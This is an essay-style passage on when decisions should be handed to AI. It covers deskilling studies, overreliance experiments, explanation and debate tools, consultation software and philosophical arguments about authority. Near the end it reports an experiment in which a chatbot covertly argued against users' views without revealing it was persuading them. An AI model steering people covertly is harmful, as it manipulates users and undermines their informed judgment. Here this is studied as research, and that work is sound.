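*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, reports that practice scores were 48% higher with the chatbot and 127% higher with the tutor. But when the students lost access to AI, those who had used the chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had never had access. Students who had used the tutor avoided most of this harm, according to *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026). Their much larger gain in practice, however, did not lead to a comparable gain afterwards, so a school that judged either tool by practice scores would have badly overrated it.

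The effect can appear within minutes. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 adults. Some could consult GPT-5 while working through a set of problems, and then everyone did three more without it. The table gives the share of those last three problems that people solved.

| Task | Had worked without AI | Had worked with AI |
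|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 73% | 57% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 77% | 71% |
| Reading comprehension | 89% | 76% |

In the first experiment, the researchers dropped anyone who solved too few of the early problems, but weak participants with AI could pass by copying its answers. The second experiment screened participants with a test before the AI was available, and the gap shrank from 16 points to six. Participants earned nothing extra for right answers and could skip a problem without penalty. In the first and third experiments, those who had used AI skipped significantly more often. So part of the gap reflects unwillingness to work without help, and the experiments were too short to show how long it lasts.

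Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning* reports that chess students who could ask an AI for help whenever they wanted learned less, and that the gap was still there weeks after training ended. The students told the researchers they knew overusing the help would hurt their learning, but they still asked for it in difficult positions. Warning junior doctors about deskilling might therefore achieve little if the AI's answer is always on the screen.

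*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested 52 working programmers on two tasks that required an unfamiliar software library. Half of them could use GPT-4o. Afterwards, everyone took a quiz without AI. Those who had used AI scored an average of 4.15 points lower out of 27, and had not finished the tasks significantly faster. The gap was largest in debugging, which means finding and explaining errors. The programmers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them themselves.

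How people used the AI seemed to matter a lot. Four programmers let it write all the code, took about 20 minutes and averaged 39% on the quiz. Seven asked it only about concepts, took about 22 minutes and averaged 65%. Two had it write the code, then questioned it until they understood, and averaged 86%. These groups were tiny, and people chose their own approach, so those who scored higher might have learned well anyway. Liu and colleagues found the same pattern in their second experiment, with the same limitation. People who said they mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76%, about as many as people who had never had AI.

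Longer-term data from real practice fit this pattern but are harder to interpret. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming site, from 2018 to 2025. Most users whose practice showed stronger signs of AI use improved more slowly, but those who qualified for elite contests did not. The contests may have selected people who used AI to practise more rather than less.

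### Losing the ability to judge the machine

People can keep getting good results with a machine while losing the ability to notice when it is wrong. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026) describes this at a hospital that used AI to plan radiation treatment for cancer. The plans looked good and took less time, but staff were losing their skill at making plans by hand and at checking the quality of finished ones. The evidence comes from interviews, observation and an informal exercise in which a couple of planners worked without the AI, so it doesn't show how common or how large the problem is.

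The hospital's ordinary records would not have shown this. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that data on how people use AI show them using skills they already have, but not whether they are forming new ones. To find out, an organisation has to test people without AI.

*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* also describes an experiment in which people judged whether claims were true. AI improved their judgments while they were using it, but over several weeks they became less accurate at judging new claims alone right after a session.

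People who keep a skill may still be unable to judge an AI's decisions. Bainbridge noted that if a computer decides because human judgment is not good enough, the person monitoring it has no sound basis for saying which of its decisions are acceptable. A doctor who would get 60 cases in 1,000 wrong can't reliably find the ten that a program gets wrong, however much she practises. Her skill would still help her recognise gross errors, such as a dose ten times too high. The hospital would learn more about subtler errors from patients' outcomes, or from a second program that makes different mistakes, than from her review.

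### When a lost skill is no loss

Few people regret that they can no longer do long division quickly. Margondai and colleagues call the evidence of deskilling in real workplaces thin, and contrast it with a large body of research on earlier technologies that suggests the opposite. People may be better off losing a skill if they spend the freed time on something more useful. For example, a doctor who no longer calculates stroke risk might use that time to ask about her patient's fears.

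This reply holds only when the machine stays available, someone without the skill can see its failures, and the skill doesn't support another one that people still need.

Calculators easily meet the first condition, availability, since most people carry one in their phone. Availability matters less when work can safely stop until the tool is repaired, which isn't possible for an aircraft in flight. When a plant is simple and cheap to shut down, Bainbridge recommended shutting it down automatically, which makes an operator's emergency skills unnecessary.

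A calculator rarely fails, but people press the wrong keys. Someone who can estimate will see that 48 × 21 can't be 10,080, so the ability to estimate is worth keeping even if long multiplication is not. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously", and warned that some instead compensate for a growing fault until nobody can control it. The blood-thinner program's failures would also be hard to see. If it wrongly withholds the drug, the patient may have a stroke a year later, but so will some patients it treated correctly.

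Liu and colleagues rely on the third condition when they respond to the comparison with calculators. A child who never understands fractions will struggle with algebra, even though machines can do fractions. The condition matters much less for an adult who has already learned algebra. The doctor's practice in judging the risk of a bleed probably helps her with many other drugs, so delegating this one decision could make her worse at decisions the hospital has not delegated.

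### What it is worth to be able to take a decision back

Keeping a skill that fails one of these conditions has an *option value* because it lets people change course later if they need to. Suppose a hospital uses a program to make 1,000 blood-thinner decisions a year. Doctors would get 60 of them wrong if they had kept in practice and 120 if they hadn't. Each year there is a 5% chance that the program becomes much less accurate, perhaps after a faulty update, and a 5% chance that the hospital has to stop using it. The hospital notices any problem at once and uses either the program or the doctors for the rest of the year, whichever is better.

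| The program that year | Chance | Errors if doctors are in practice | Errors if they are not | Errors avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works normally (10 errors) | 90% | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Becomes less accurate (80 errors) | 5% | 60 | 80 | 20 |
| Is unavailable | 5% | 60 | 120 | 60 |

Keeping doctors in practice avoids an average of 0.05 × 20 + 0.05 × 60 = 4 errors a year. In the second row, the hospital without practised doctors notices that the program has got worse but keeps using it, because its doctors would now do even worse.

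Keeping doctors in practice also costs money. Suppose one doctor decides 50 old cases a year, at $50 each for her time. That costs $2,500, or $625 for each of the four errors avoided. If the hospital needs ten such doctors, it costs $6,250 per error. Because the cases are old, she can learn what happened to the patients. If she instead decided 50 current cases without the program, she would make about 2.5 more errors than the program would (50 × 5%), which would cancel more than half of the benefit. With ten doctors, practice on current cases would cause 25 extra errors a year to avoid four.

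The answer also depends on how quickly a skill returns. If out-of-practice doctors recover fully after 200 cases, they make only 12 more errors than practised ones in either kind of bad year. The average benefit of staying in practice then falls from four errors a year to 1.2, and the hospital might reasonably let the skill lapse. This applies only to doctors who once had the skill. If they have all retired, their successors may need years of training, and hospitals that all depend on the same program could not lend each other staff.

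Other professions have long faced this problem. MITRE's *The Doing* (2021), a review of research on retaining skills, notes that soldiers must stay ready for tasks they may never perform for real. Bainbridge suggested that operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift or, if that is unrealistic, practise on a simulator. Simulators, even crude ones, can teach the basic behaviour of a process, but they can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of.

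Practising only familiar problems may not help much either. The pilots who said they sometimes practised with puzzling instrument readings did no better than the others when their instruments failed, and Casner and colleagues suspect that their training repeated the same few failures. The hospital's 50 old cases should therefore include unusual ones. Nobody knows whether 50 is enough, and *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* lists the effect of requiring such a reserve of skill as something researchers still have to measure. In the meantime, the hospital could test its doctors without the program once a year and add practice if their scores fall.

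## Can better tools improve human judgment instead?

In most of the experiments that support premise 4, the AI gives an answer and a person accepts or rejects it. If people use that kind of help badly, the hospital could let the program decide, but it could also change what the doctor sees. The program might make her write down her own view first, show her the relevant pages of the record without a recommendation, or look for gaps in her reasoning. She would still do the thinking, which might keep her in practice.

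To be useful, such a tool has to help her reject the program's errors without making her reject its correct answers. Some designs make people more suspicious of the program but no better at telling when it is wrong.

### Making people think first

Pilots use checklists, and doctors sometimes take a "diagnostic time-out", to interrupt snap judgments. *Cognitive forcing* features in an interface do the same for AI advice by making people think before they see or accept it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three versions with 199 people in *To Trust or to Think*.

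The participants looked at photographs of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a replacement that had less but tasted similar. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. In the ordinary designs, its suggestion appeared at once, with figures for how much carbohydrate each replacement would save and how similar it would taste. In the forcing designs, people did one of the following:

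- answered first, then saw the suggestion and could change their answer
- waited 30 seconds for the suggestion while a message told them the AI was processing the image
- saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.

The table gives the results for picking out the right ingredient.

| | No AI | Ordinary designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
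| Followed the AI, when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing substantially reduced overreliance but did not make people more accurate overall. Judging from the averages, when the AI was right, people picked the right ingredient about 67% of the time with forcing and 72% without it, so forcing replaced some of the overreliance with underreliance. Anyone who always followed the AI would have got 75% right overall, far more than either group.

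People rated the forcing designs as more complex than the other designs (2.95 out of 5, against 2.64). They also reported slightly less trust in the forcing designs and less desire to use them, though these two differences could be due to chance. Lower ratings for trust and preference tended to go with better performance on the meals the AI got wrong. A hospital that chose software based on what its doctors liked might therefore pick the version that protected patients least.

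Buçinca and colleagues also worried that forcing mainly helps people who enjoy thinking hard. The share who followed wrong suggestions fell from 77% to 57% among those people and from 50% to 37% among the rest. Only the first drop was statistically significant, but that doesn't establish that the groups differ, and both became about three times as likely to find the right ingredient when the AI was wrong. The evidence for an uneven benefit is stronger for the complete task, where only the people who enjoy thinking hard improved significantly.

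A gentler form of cognitive forcing shows people part of an explanation and leaves them to work out the rest. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested this with 264 people who looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 who corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced overreliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. If extra effort protected people from a machine's errors, the partial explanations should have worked better, so perhaps people need checking to be easier.

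### When explanations help

Seeing why a program reached its answer should help people notice when it is wrong. To test this, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, had people classify beer and book reviews as positive or negative and answer logic questions from the American law school admission test. They chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so nobody could do well just by copying it. Everyone with AI help saw its answer and confidence. Some also saw an explanation, which either highlighted telling phrases in the review or gave a short argument for an answer.

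On the beer reviews, people alone got 82% right, the AI got 84%, and people who saw its answer and confidence got 89%. This is synergy, because the combination beat both. Adding an explanation made no significant difference on the beer reviews, where people got 88%, or on the other two tasks. Even explanations written by a person did not help. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explanations made people do worse when the AI was wrong, because they made people more willing to accept its answer whether or not it was right. The 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues also found that explanations had no significant effect on synergy.

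Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) found that explanations did reduce overreliance in one kind of task they studied (*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*). Participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI named an exit and was right 80% of the time. For some participants, it also highlighted its route, which ran through a wall whenever the answer was wrong.

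Highlighting the AI's route made no difference on mazes of 10 × 10 or 25 × 25 squares, but on 50 × 50 mazes, people who saw the highlighted route were less likely to accept a wrong exit. When the AI wrote out its route as a list of directions ("left, up, right"), people relied on the AI as much as when it gave no explanation. In a small follow-up, the highlighting changed colour where the route broke through a wall, and the 15 people who saw this never accepted a wrong answer.

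Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefit. Consistent with this, participants accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct maze earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. An explanation should therefore reduce overreliance only if checking it takes much less effort than doing the task. For example, following a highlighted line through a large maze is much faster than solving the maze. The difference is smaller when the maze is small and quick to solve, or when the explanation is a set of written directions, which are slow to follow.

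The effort of checking also explains the earlier failures. People have to read a whole beer review to find out whether the highlighted phrases are typical of it, and by then they have done the task themselves. They also have to work through a logic question to test an argument for an answer to it.

Suppose the blood-thinner program is wrong in one case in 100, and the doctor needs five minutes to check a case and notices half of the errors. She has to check an average of 200 cases to find one error, which takes almost 17 hours. If a good explanation reduces each check to 30 seconds, she finds an error every 100 minutes. But if a new version of the program is wrong in only one case in 1,000, finding an error takes almost 17 hours again. For checking to stay worthwhile, explanations would have to speed it up as fast as the program became more accurate.

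Mazes are also unusual because a route that reaches an exit without crossing a wall proves that the exit is right. Doctors have no such proof for a stroke-risk estimate built from thousands of small signs. The program could list the ten signs that counted most, but the doctor couldn't quickly tell whether it had weighted them properly. Explanations can still help people decide which cases to delegate, as the charts did for the estate agents described earlier.

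### Evidence without a verdict

A program can also find evidence for a doctor without recommending a decision. If it shows her the page of a patient's record that reports a bleed in the brain, she can confirm the bleed in seconds and decide for herself what to do.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) compared this with other kinds of help for people judging whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were factually accurate. An AI fact-checker searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them, and gave a verdict with a confidence score. It judged 87.7% of 1,918 sentences correctly. People without help judged 75.1% correctly, or 80.6% when several people voted on each sentence.

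The fact-checker was much less accurate on the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest, getting 60.5% of them right. Different groups of people saw different parts of its output for these sentences, and the table compares several of these groups with people who had no help.

| What people saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results | No clear effect | No clear effect |
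| Search results and quotations | Better | No clear effect |
| Verdict alone | Better | No clear effect |
| Verdict and confidence score | Better | Worse |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdict | Better | Worse |
| Two opposing cases | No clear effect | No clear effect |

When people were shown search results and quotations, their accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% on the sentences the AI had got right, and they did no worse on the sentences it had got wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised their accuracy to 86% when the AI was right, but made them significantly more likely to be misled when it was wrong. Showing the verdict alone appears harmless in the table only because its harmful effect narrowly missed statistical significance.

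Jain and colleagues also tested selective automation. When the AI decided the sentences it was confident about and unassisted people voted on the other 280, 89.3% of all verdicts were right. When the people could see the AI's search results and quotations, accuracy rose to 91.3%. In the fact-checking experiment described earlier, showing people the AI's probability on the cases it passed to them raised accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. Unlike a probability estimate, a quotation can give people facts they did not know.

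Practice may account for part of the improvement, because many of the people who saw the quotations could already have taken part in earlier rounds. In a later round, the accuracy of unassisted people from the same pool had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, and dividing the cases between them and the AI raised accuracy to 90.3%. By then the quotations no longer produced a significant benefit, and showing people everything, including the AI's verdict and confidence, made them less accurate than giving them no help. An organisation would therefore have to keep testing a tool after its staff are used to the work.

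Evidence also has to be easy to reach. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) cite an earlier experiment in which people clicked on an AI's sources only 22% to 28% of the time. In their own experiment, 208 people judged an AI's verdicts on eight claims and could open the documents behind each verdict without leaving the page. Participants named the documents as the most useful thing on the screen, whether or not the AI was right. They used the documents less when the AI also gave a written explanation, which suggests that people can rely on a fluent explanation in place of the evidence.

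Looking at evidence without a recommendation takes longer. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, had 290 people decide whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme. People who explored the evidence for themselves took 48.5 seconds per puzzle, and those who saw a recommendation took 28.9. There was no significant difference in accuracy between them, but the recommendation changed the kind of mistake people made. Benk and Miller measured this with two quantities from signal detection theory:

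d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)]

H is the share of real themes that someone reports, F is the share of absent themes that they report, and Z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. d′ measures how well someone tells real themes from absent ones, and c measures how much evidence they want before reporting a theme. Someone who reports 80% of real themes and 20% of absent ones has a d′ of 1.68 and a c of 0. Someone who reports 90% and 34% has almost the same d′ but a c of about −0.43, because they accept weaker evidence.

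People who saw recommendations had a lower c than people without AI, by 0.19 to 0.34 depending on the design. People who explored the evidence did not differ significantly from those without AI. Benk and Miller call the shift a hidden bias, but accepting weaker evidence may have suited the task better, because people without AI were so reluctant to report a theme (c was about 1.16). The same shift would be harmful in their other example, where a forensic analyst decides whether a file identifies a suspect, because a false yes is much worse there than a false no.

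Evidence alone may also fail to change people's minds once they have decided. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) tested AI support with clinicians who make time-critical decisions about life-saving treatment. The clinicians made better decisions when AI gave them both a summary of the patient's information and a recommendation than when they had no AI. The paper suggests that a summary alone may not challenge clinicians as a conflicting recommendation does, because people under time pressure look for evidence that supports their first idea.

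### Arguing both sides, or arguing with the user

A tool can challenge people without giving its own verdict by having two AIs argue opposite sides. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge factual claims about the disease. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued for and against a claim over three rounds, and the judge could question either one. In others, a single copy argued for one side, which was correct about half the time. Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with the debate but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with the single adviser.

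A real adviser would rarely be wrong half the time, so this comparison favours debate. The published results make it possible to estimate how a better adviser would have done. After hearing an adviser who argued for the right answer, judges were correct about 84% of the time, and after hearing one who argued for the wrong answer, about 37%. If the adviser is right with probability p, the judges' accuracy should be roughly

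0.84p + 0.37(1 − p)

Judges' accuracy would exceed 70.1% once the adviser was right more than about 70% of the time, assuming people would respond to a better adviser in the same way. An adviser that was right 90% of the time would bring judges to about 79%, although they would do better by always believing it. Debate is therefore most useful when nobody knows how far to trust the AI, or when its makers may have a reason to mislead.

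AI can also judge debates. When Rahman and colleagues gave the debates to AI judges that imitated people with various backgrounds and beliefs, the AI judges were right 78.5% of the time. But debate doesn't always help. In the experiment by Jain and colleagues, people who saw one AI-written case for each side did about as well as people who saw nothing, perhaps because the two cases cancelled out or because people ignored both. Unlike Rahman's judges, these readers could not ask questions.

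An AI could play devil's advocate in a group. Managers have long given this job to a colleague, but people are often unconvincing when they argue for something they don't believe, according to *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026). The same paper describes an experiment by Chiang and colleagues in which a language model played devil's advocate while groups made predictions about risk. The model improved the groups' decisions under some conditions.

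Other tools start from what the user thinks. In *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself*, Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked 21 people to adjust an investment portfolio for a cautious 40-year-old, choosing from 31 funds. One assistant recommended funds. With the other, people wrote down what they planned to do and why, and the assistant added comments to their text. If someone planned to buy two technology funds to spread their risk, it might point out that the two funds hold many of the same companies.

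The comments led to slightly better portfolios than the recommendations did and fitted more easily into people's thinking. The recommendations took less effort to use and gave people more new ideas. Participants were evenly split over which assistant they preferred. With 21 people, the difference in results is only suggestive, but it exposes a weakness in tools that comment on a user's plan. Such a tool can improve the plan without pointing out a better one that the user did not think of.

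An assistant could also just ask questions. *Engaging with AI* (2025) reports that AI-written questions encouraged people to reflect, but could also reduce their trust in the AI by drawing attention to flaws in its reasoning. Reduced trust would be an improvement for a doctor who trusts a program too much.

### When nobody can read everything

Sometimes a group has to make a decision when its members have written far more than any of them can read. A government, for example, may receive tens of thousands of replies to a proposal. Delegating the decision to AI makes less sense here than it does for a diagnosis, since the point of asking people is to find out what they want, but a person or a program still has to condense the replies.

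Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a tool for small groups, the Habermas Machine, and described it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). They named it after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who held that political decisions gain legitimacy from free discussion among equals. It works in five steps:

1. Each member privately writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
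2. A language model drafts several statements that the whole group might endorse.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and the machine uses the predictions to select the most promising ones.
4. The members rank these, and write criticisms of the winner.
5. The machine revises the statement in response, and the members vote again.

More than 5,000 people in the United Kingdom took part in the experiments. They preferred the machine's statement to a human mediator's 56% of the time, and rated it clearer and less biased. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points. The revised statements took account of the minority's criticisms instead of simply restating the majority's view.

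A 56% preference is a modest lead, and the mediators were ordinary participants, not professionals. The machine's greater advantage is that it could serve thousands of groups at once. But it does not check facts, so a group that starts with a false belief could agree on a statement that repeats it. The experiments measured agreement and satisfaction, which matter for legitimacy but don't establish that the groups chose well.

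Polis, an open-source website, handles much larger groups without a language model. People post short statements, and others vote to agree, disagree or pass. Nobody can reply, which removes the usual way for an online argument to start. The software sorts people into groups by how they vote and looks for statements that every group supports. Taiwan's government used it in 2015 while working out how to regulate Uber.

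Christopher Small and colleagues explain in *Polis* (2021) how the software scores statements. For each group, it estimates the probability that a member agrees with a statement, then multiplies these probabilities. Suppose one group has 800 members and another has 200. If 75% of the large group and 10% of the small one agree with a statement, it has 62% support overall but scores only about 0.75 × 0.10, or 0.08. A statement that 60% of each group supports has slightly less support overall but scores 0.36. The software therefore ranks the second statement higher, which a simple majority vote would not do. Whether that is fairer is a political question, and whoever chooses the formula settles it in advance. The result also depends on who votes.

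Governments have begun to use language models for formal consultations. The UK government's Incubator for Artificial Intelligence built a tool called Consult, which reads every response, proposes a list of themes for officials to edit, and then labels each response with the themes it mentions. In 2025 it evaluated the tool on a Scottish consultation about non-surgical cosmetic procedures, which had drawn more than 2,000 responses. It measured how well the tool's labels matched those of human reviewers with the F1 score:

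F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Precision, P, is the share of the tool's labels that the reviewers accepted, and recall, R, is the share of the reviewers' labels that the tool found. The average score was 0.76. If precision and recall were equal, about one in four of the tool's labels would have been wrong, and it would have missed about one in four of the correct labels. The Incubator reported that these disagreements had little effect on which themes were most common. That is plausible if the errors were spread evenly, and the tool may be good enough for officials who only want to know the main concerns. People reading thousands of responses also disagree about how to label them.

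In a later review of the water industry, the tool sorted more than 50,000 responses in about two hours, and experts spent 22 hours checking its work. That is about 1.6 seconds per response, so the experts can have read only a small part of them. People still decided what to recommend, but they had delegated most of the reading to the tool.

### Effort, omissions and steering

Many of these tools require people to do more work. Each session in the COVID-19 experiment took about 11 minutes, so a debate for each of 1,000 decisions would take more than 180 hours. A researcher quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* expects professionals may accept the extra work when the stakes are high, but people making routine choices will abandon any tool that makes them think, however much it would help.

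Some professionals avoid AI tools for a different reason. In *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making*, Sokol, Fackler and Vogt (2025) argue that most "decision support" in medicine hands doctors a ready-made conclusion that competes with their own judgment. They describe two patients who have identical measurements at one moment, though one is recovering and the other is getting worse. A program that uses only those measurements makes the same prediction for both. A chart of how each patient had changed would be useful to a doctor. Sokol and colleagues add that a modest tool that doctors actually use can help more patients than a powerful one they ignore, but they report no experiment comparing the two.

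A summary also determines what people see. Suppose three of 2,000 responses come from nurses who describe an injury nobody else has thought of. A list of the ten most common themes would leave the injury out, although it might be the most important fact in the consultation. Reading a random 100 responses would give officials only about a 14% chance of finding any of the three. They could instead ask the tool for responses that fit none of the themes, but they would depend on the tool to recognise them. The same problem affects tools that show evidence without a verdict, because the program chooses the quotations.

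Someone could deliberately exploit this dependence. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. AI's persuasiveness can also do good. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) reports that talking to an AI made people less likely to believe false claims, though it did not lastingly improve their ability to spot new ones.

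Covert steering seems to be much weaker than open persuasion. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) describes an experiment with 3,160 people. A chatbot argued against each user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up, without revealing that it was trying to persuade them. After eight weeks, opinions had moved by the equivalent of one percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single openly persuasive conversation.

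This is reassuring about general-purpose assistants, but less so about decision tools. With the chatbot, the subject had to come up first, and users already had an opinion on it. A doctor who asks a program for the evidence on a patient raises the subject herself, and she may have no opinion yet. The open conversation also suggests that telling people a tool is trying to persuade them gives them little protection. A hospital could get a second summary from another company's model, which would help if the two models did not share a bias.

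### Using tools within selective automation

In the earlier hospital example, the program alone gets 859 of 1,000 decisions right, doctors who decide every case with its advice get 855, and selective automation gets 904. Suppose an evidence tool raises doctors' accuracy on the 300 difficult cases from 75% to 80% and makes no difference on the 700 routine ones. Doctors who decide every case would then get 870 right, 11 more than the program alone but 34 fewer than selective automation. If the hospital keeps selective automation and gives doctors the tool for the difficult cases, the total rises to 919. Doctors also spend the extra time needed to use the tool on 300 cases instead of 1,000.

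The tool becomes more valuable when the program improves. The second version of the program gets 902 cases right on its own, and passing the difficult ones to doctors adds only nine, or 24 if the doctors use the evidence tool. Better tools can therefore postpone the point at which a doctor's review no longer helps, but not indefinitely, because a program that got 85% of the difficult cases right would beat even doctors who use the tool.

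When an AI is far more accurate than people on nearly every case, a tool that leaves every decision to people will usually do worse than selective automation and cost much more. Such a tool also can't help when there is no time to think. Nobody can hold a debate about each of a bank's ten million daily card payments, although the managers who choose the threshold could debate where to set it.

Selective automation, however, depends on records of past cases with known outcomes. A hospital can collect such records for strokes and bleeds. A town deciding whether to close its main street to cars has no record of right answers, so it can't work out which part of the decision a machine would make better. It can still use a tool that summarises what residents have written, as long as they can see what the summary left out and object to the omissions.

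## Which decisions should people keep even if a machine decides better?

Premise 5 is that people who hand over a decision lose nothing comparable in value to what they gain. Lost skill counts against this premise, but a hospital can measure skill and pay to maintain it. Other losses do not depend on how good the decisions are. A patient may want to choose his own treatment even if a program would choose better, and citizens who never agreed to be governed by a program may object to it even if it governs them well.

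### When should someone accept an authority?

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that people normally have reason to accept an authority if following its directives would help them act better on the reasons they already have. He called this the *normal justification thesis*. For example, someone with no sense of direction who wants to reach the station should follow a navigation app. Raz had governments in mind, but the thesis can apply to a program too.

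The answer can vary from person to person. Raz thought a government might have authority on drug safety over most people, but not over an expert pharmacologist who knows more than its officials. Similarly, the blood-thinner program might have authority over a junior doctor but not a cardiologist, or in routine cases but not unusual ones.

Raz also argued that an authority's directive should replace a person's own weighing of the reasons behind it. A doctor who follows the program only when she agrees with it gains nothing from its better judgment. Raz allowed that people might still reject directives that are clearly wrong, and he distinguished clear mistakes from large ones. Suppose someone adds thirty numbers, only one of which has a decimal fraction, and gets a whole number. The mistake is clear even if it is tiny, while a total that is off by several thousand might look fine to anyone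 who doesn't redo the sum. So a doctor could overrule a clearly wrong dose, such as one ten times too high, without claiming to judge strokes better than the program does.

In *The Problem of Authority* (2006), Raz set out a second requirement, the *independence condition*. An authority is legitimate only on matters where acting on the right reasons is more important than deciding for oneself. Most people would want to choose their own spouse even if an app could make a better match.

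A treatment choice involves both kinds of matter. The patient loses nothing important when a program estimates his risk of a stroke. But as in the earlier example, whether he should take the drug also depends on how bad he thinks a bleed would be compared with a stroke. That judgment is about which kind of life he could bear, so the independence condition is a good reason to let him decide.

Autonomy is a much stronger reason for patients to keep their part of a medical decision than for doctors to keep theirs. A doctor's job is to act for the patient, and her interest in making her own choices can't justify giving him worse care.

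The case is harder if a program can also predict the patient's values. It might predict, from thousands of similar patients, that he would later regret refusing the drug. Raz gave no formula for how much worse someone's own choice may be before the independence condition stops protecting it. Medical law in many countries lets a competent adult refuse treatment even if refusal will probably be fatal. The patient may also tell the hospital to do whatever the program recommends, and that is still his decision as long as he can change his mind.

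An unconscious patient can't make decisions, so someone else has to guess what the patient would want. In *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (2006), David Shalowitz and colleagues combined 16 studies and found that relatives and other surrogates predicted patients' preferences correctly 68% of the time. There would be a strong case for following a program that predicted them better, although some patients might prefer to have their family decide, even if the family gets it wrong.

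### Does being right give anyone the right to rule?

Public decisions bind people who disagree with them. The philosopher David Estlund argued in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that knowing best does not entitle anyone to make such decisions. His reply to a would-be ruler is "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Similarly, a doctor may know that her neighbour eats too much salt, but that does not give her the right to take the salt out of his kitchen.

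Estlund accepted that some people know more about politics than others. But he held that political power needs a justification acceptable from every reasonable point of view, and reasonable people disagree about who is wise. Even a well-educated group might share a bias that nobody has noticed. An AI company would have the same difficulty. It might show that its program forecasts unemployment better than any economist, but that would not settle how much unemployment a country should accept in return for lower inflation.

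Jason Brennan gave a strong reply in *Against Democracy* (2016), arguing that people have a right not to have high-stakes decisions imposed on them incompetently. Nobody should have to go to prison because a jury ignored the evidence, and a bad election result also harms people who voted against it. On this view, the majority too needs to justify its authority over others.

Estlund could answer that equal votes don't require anyone to accept that a neighbour is wiser. But he also thought democracy had to make better decisions than chance, since a coin toss would be just as fair. His view therefore gives accuracy some weight, and a machine with a long public record of much better decisions would make his position harder to defend. An elected government could also authorise a program to make some decisions, much as many legislatures let central banks set interest rates. The program's authority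 would then come from the vote, and voters would need a realistic way to withdraw it.

In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), John Danaher adapted Estlund's argument to "algocracy," or government by algorithm. He argued that public decisions are legitimate only if people can take part in them and understand them, and that algorithms increasingly make this difficult. Relying on algorithms can therefore make government less legitimate even if its results improve, but refusing to use them would sacrifice those improvements. Danaher also doubted that human reviewers, or technology to help people follow the algorithms, would solve the problem. The experiments on people supervising machines give his doubts some support.

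The best reply is that human decisions can be just as hard to understand. A judge may sincerely give reasons that had little to do with the sentence, and nobody can rerun the hearing with a younger defendant to see whether age mattered. Anyone with access to a program can run that test by changing the defendant's age. Often only the company selling the program has that access, but a government could demand it before buying.

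This reply works better for individual cases than for government as a whole. Citizens who can test one program might still not understand a budget well enough to debate it before an election if hundreds of programs wrote it together. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari's fear that within 5 to 20 years people "will just have no idea what is happening anymore".

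### When people disagree about the goal

Better predictions can't settle a dispute about fairness. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk of reoffending, and found that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white ones to have received a high score. The program's maker replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups.

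Both claims can be true. Alexandra Chouldechova showed why in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017). Let p be the share of a group who reoffend, PPV the share of people with a high score who reoffend, and FNR the share of reoffenders whom the program misses. The share of non-reoffenders who wrongly get a high score is then

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If an outcome is more common in one group than in another, a program that predicts it imperfectly can't have the same three rates for both groups. These are the share of people it flags who have the outcome (PPV), the share of people with the outcome whom it misses (FNR), and the share of people without the outcome whom it flags (FPR). In this invented example, PPV is 60% and FNR is 40% for both groups, so FPR must differ between them.

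| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
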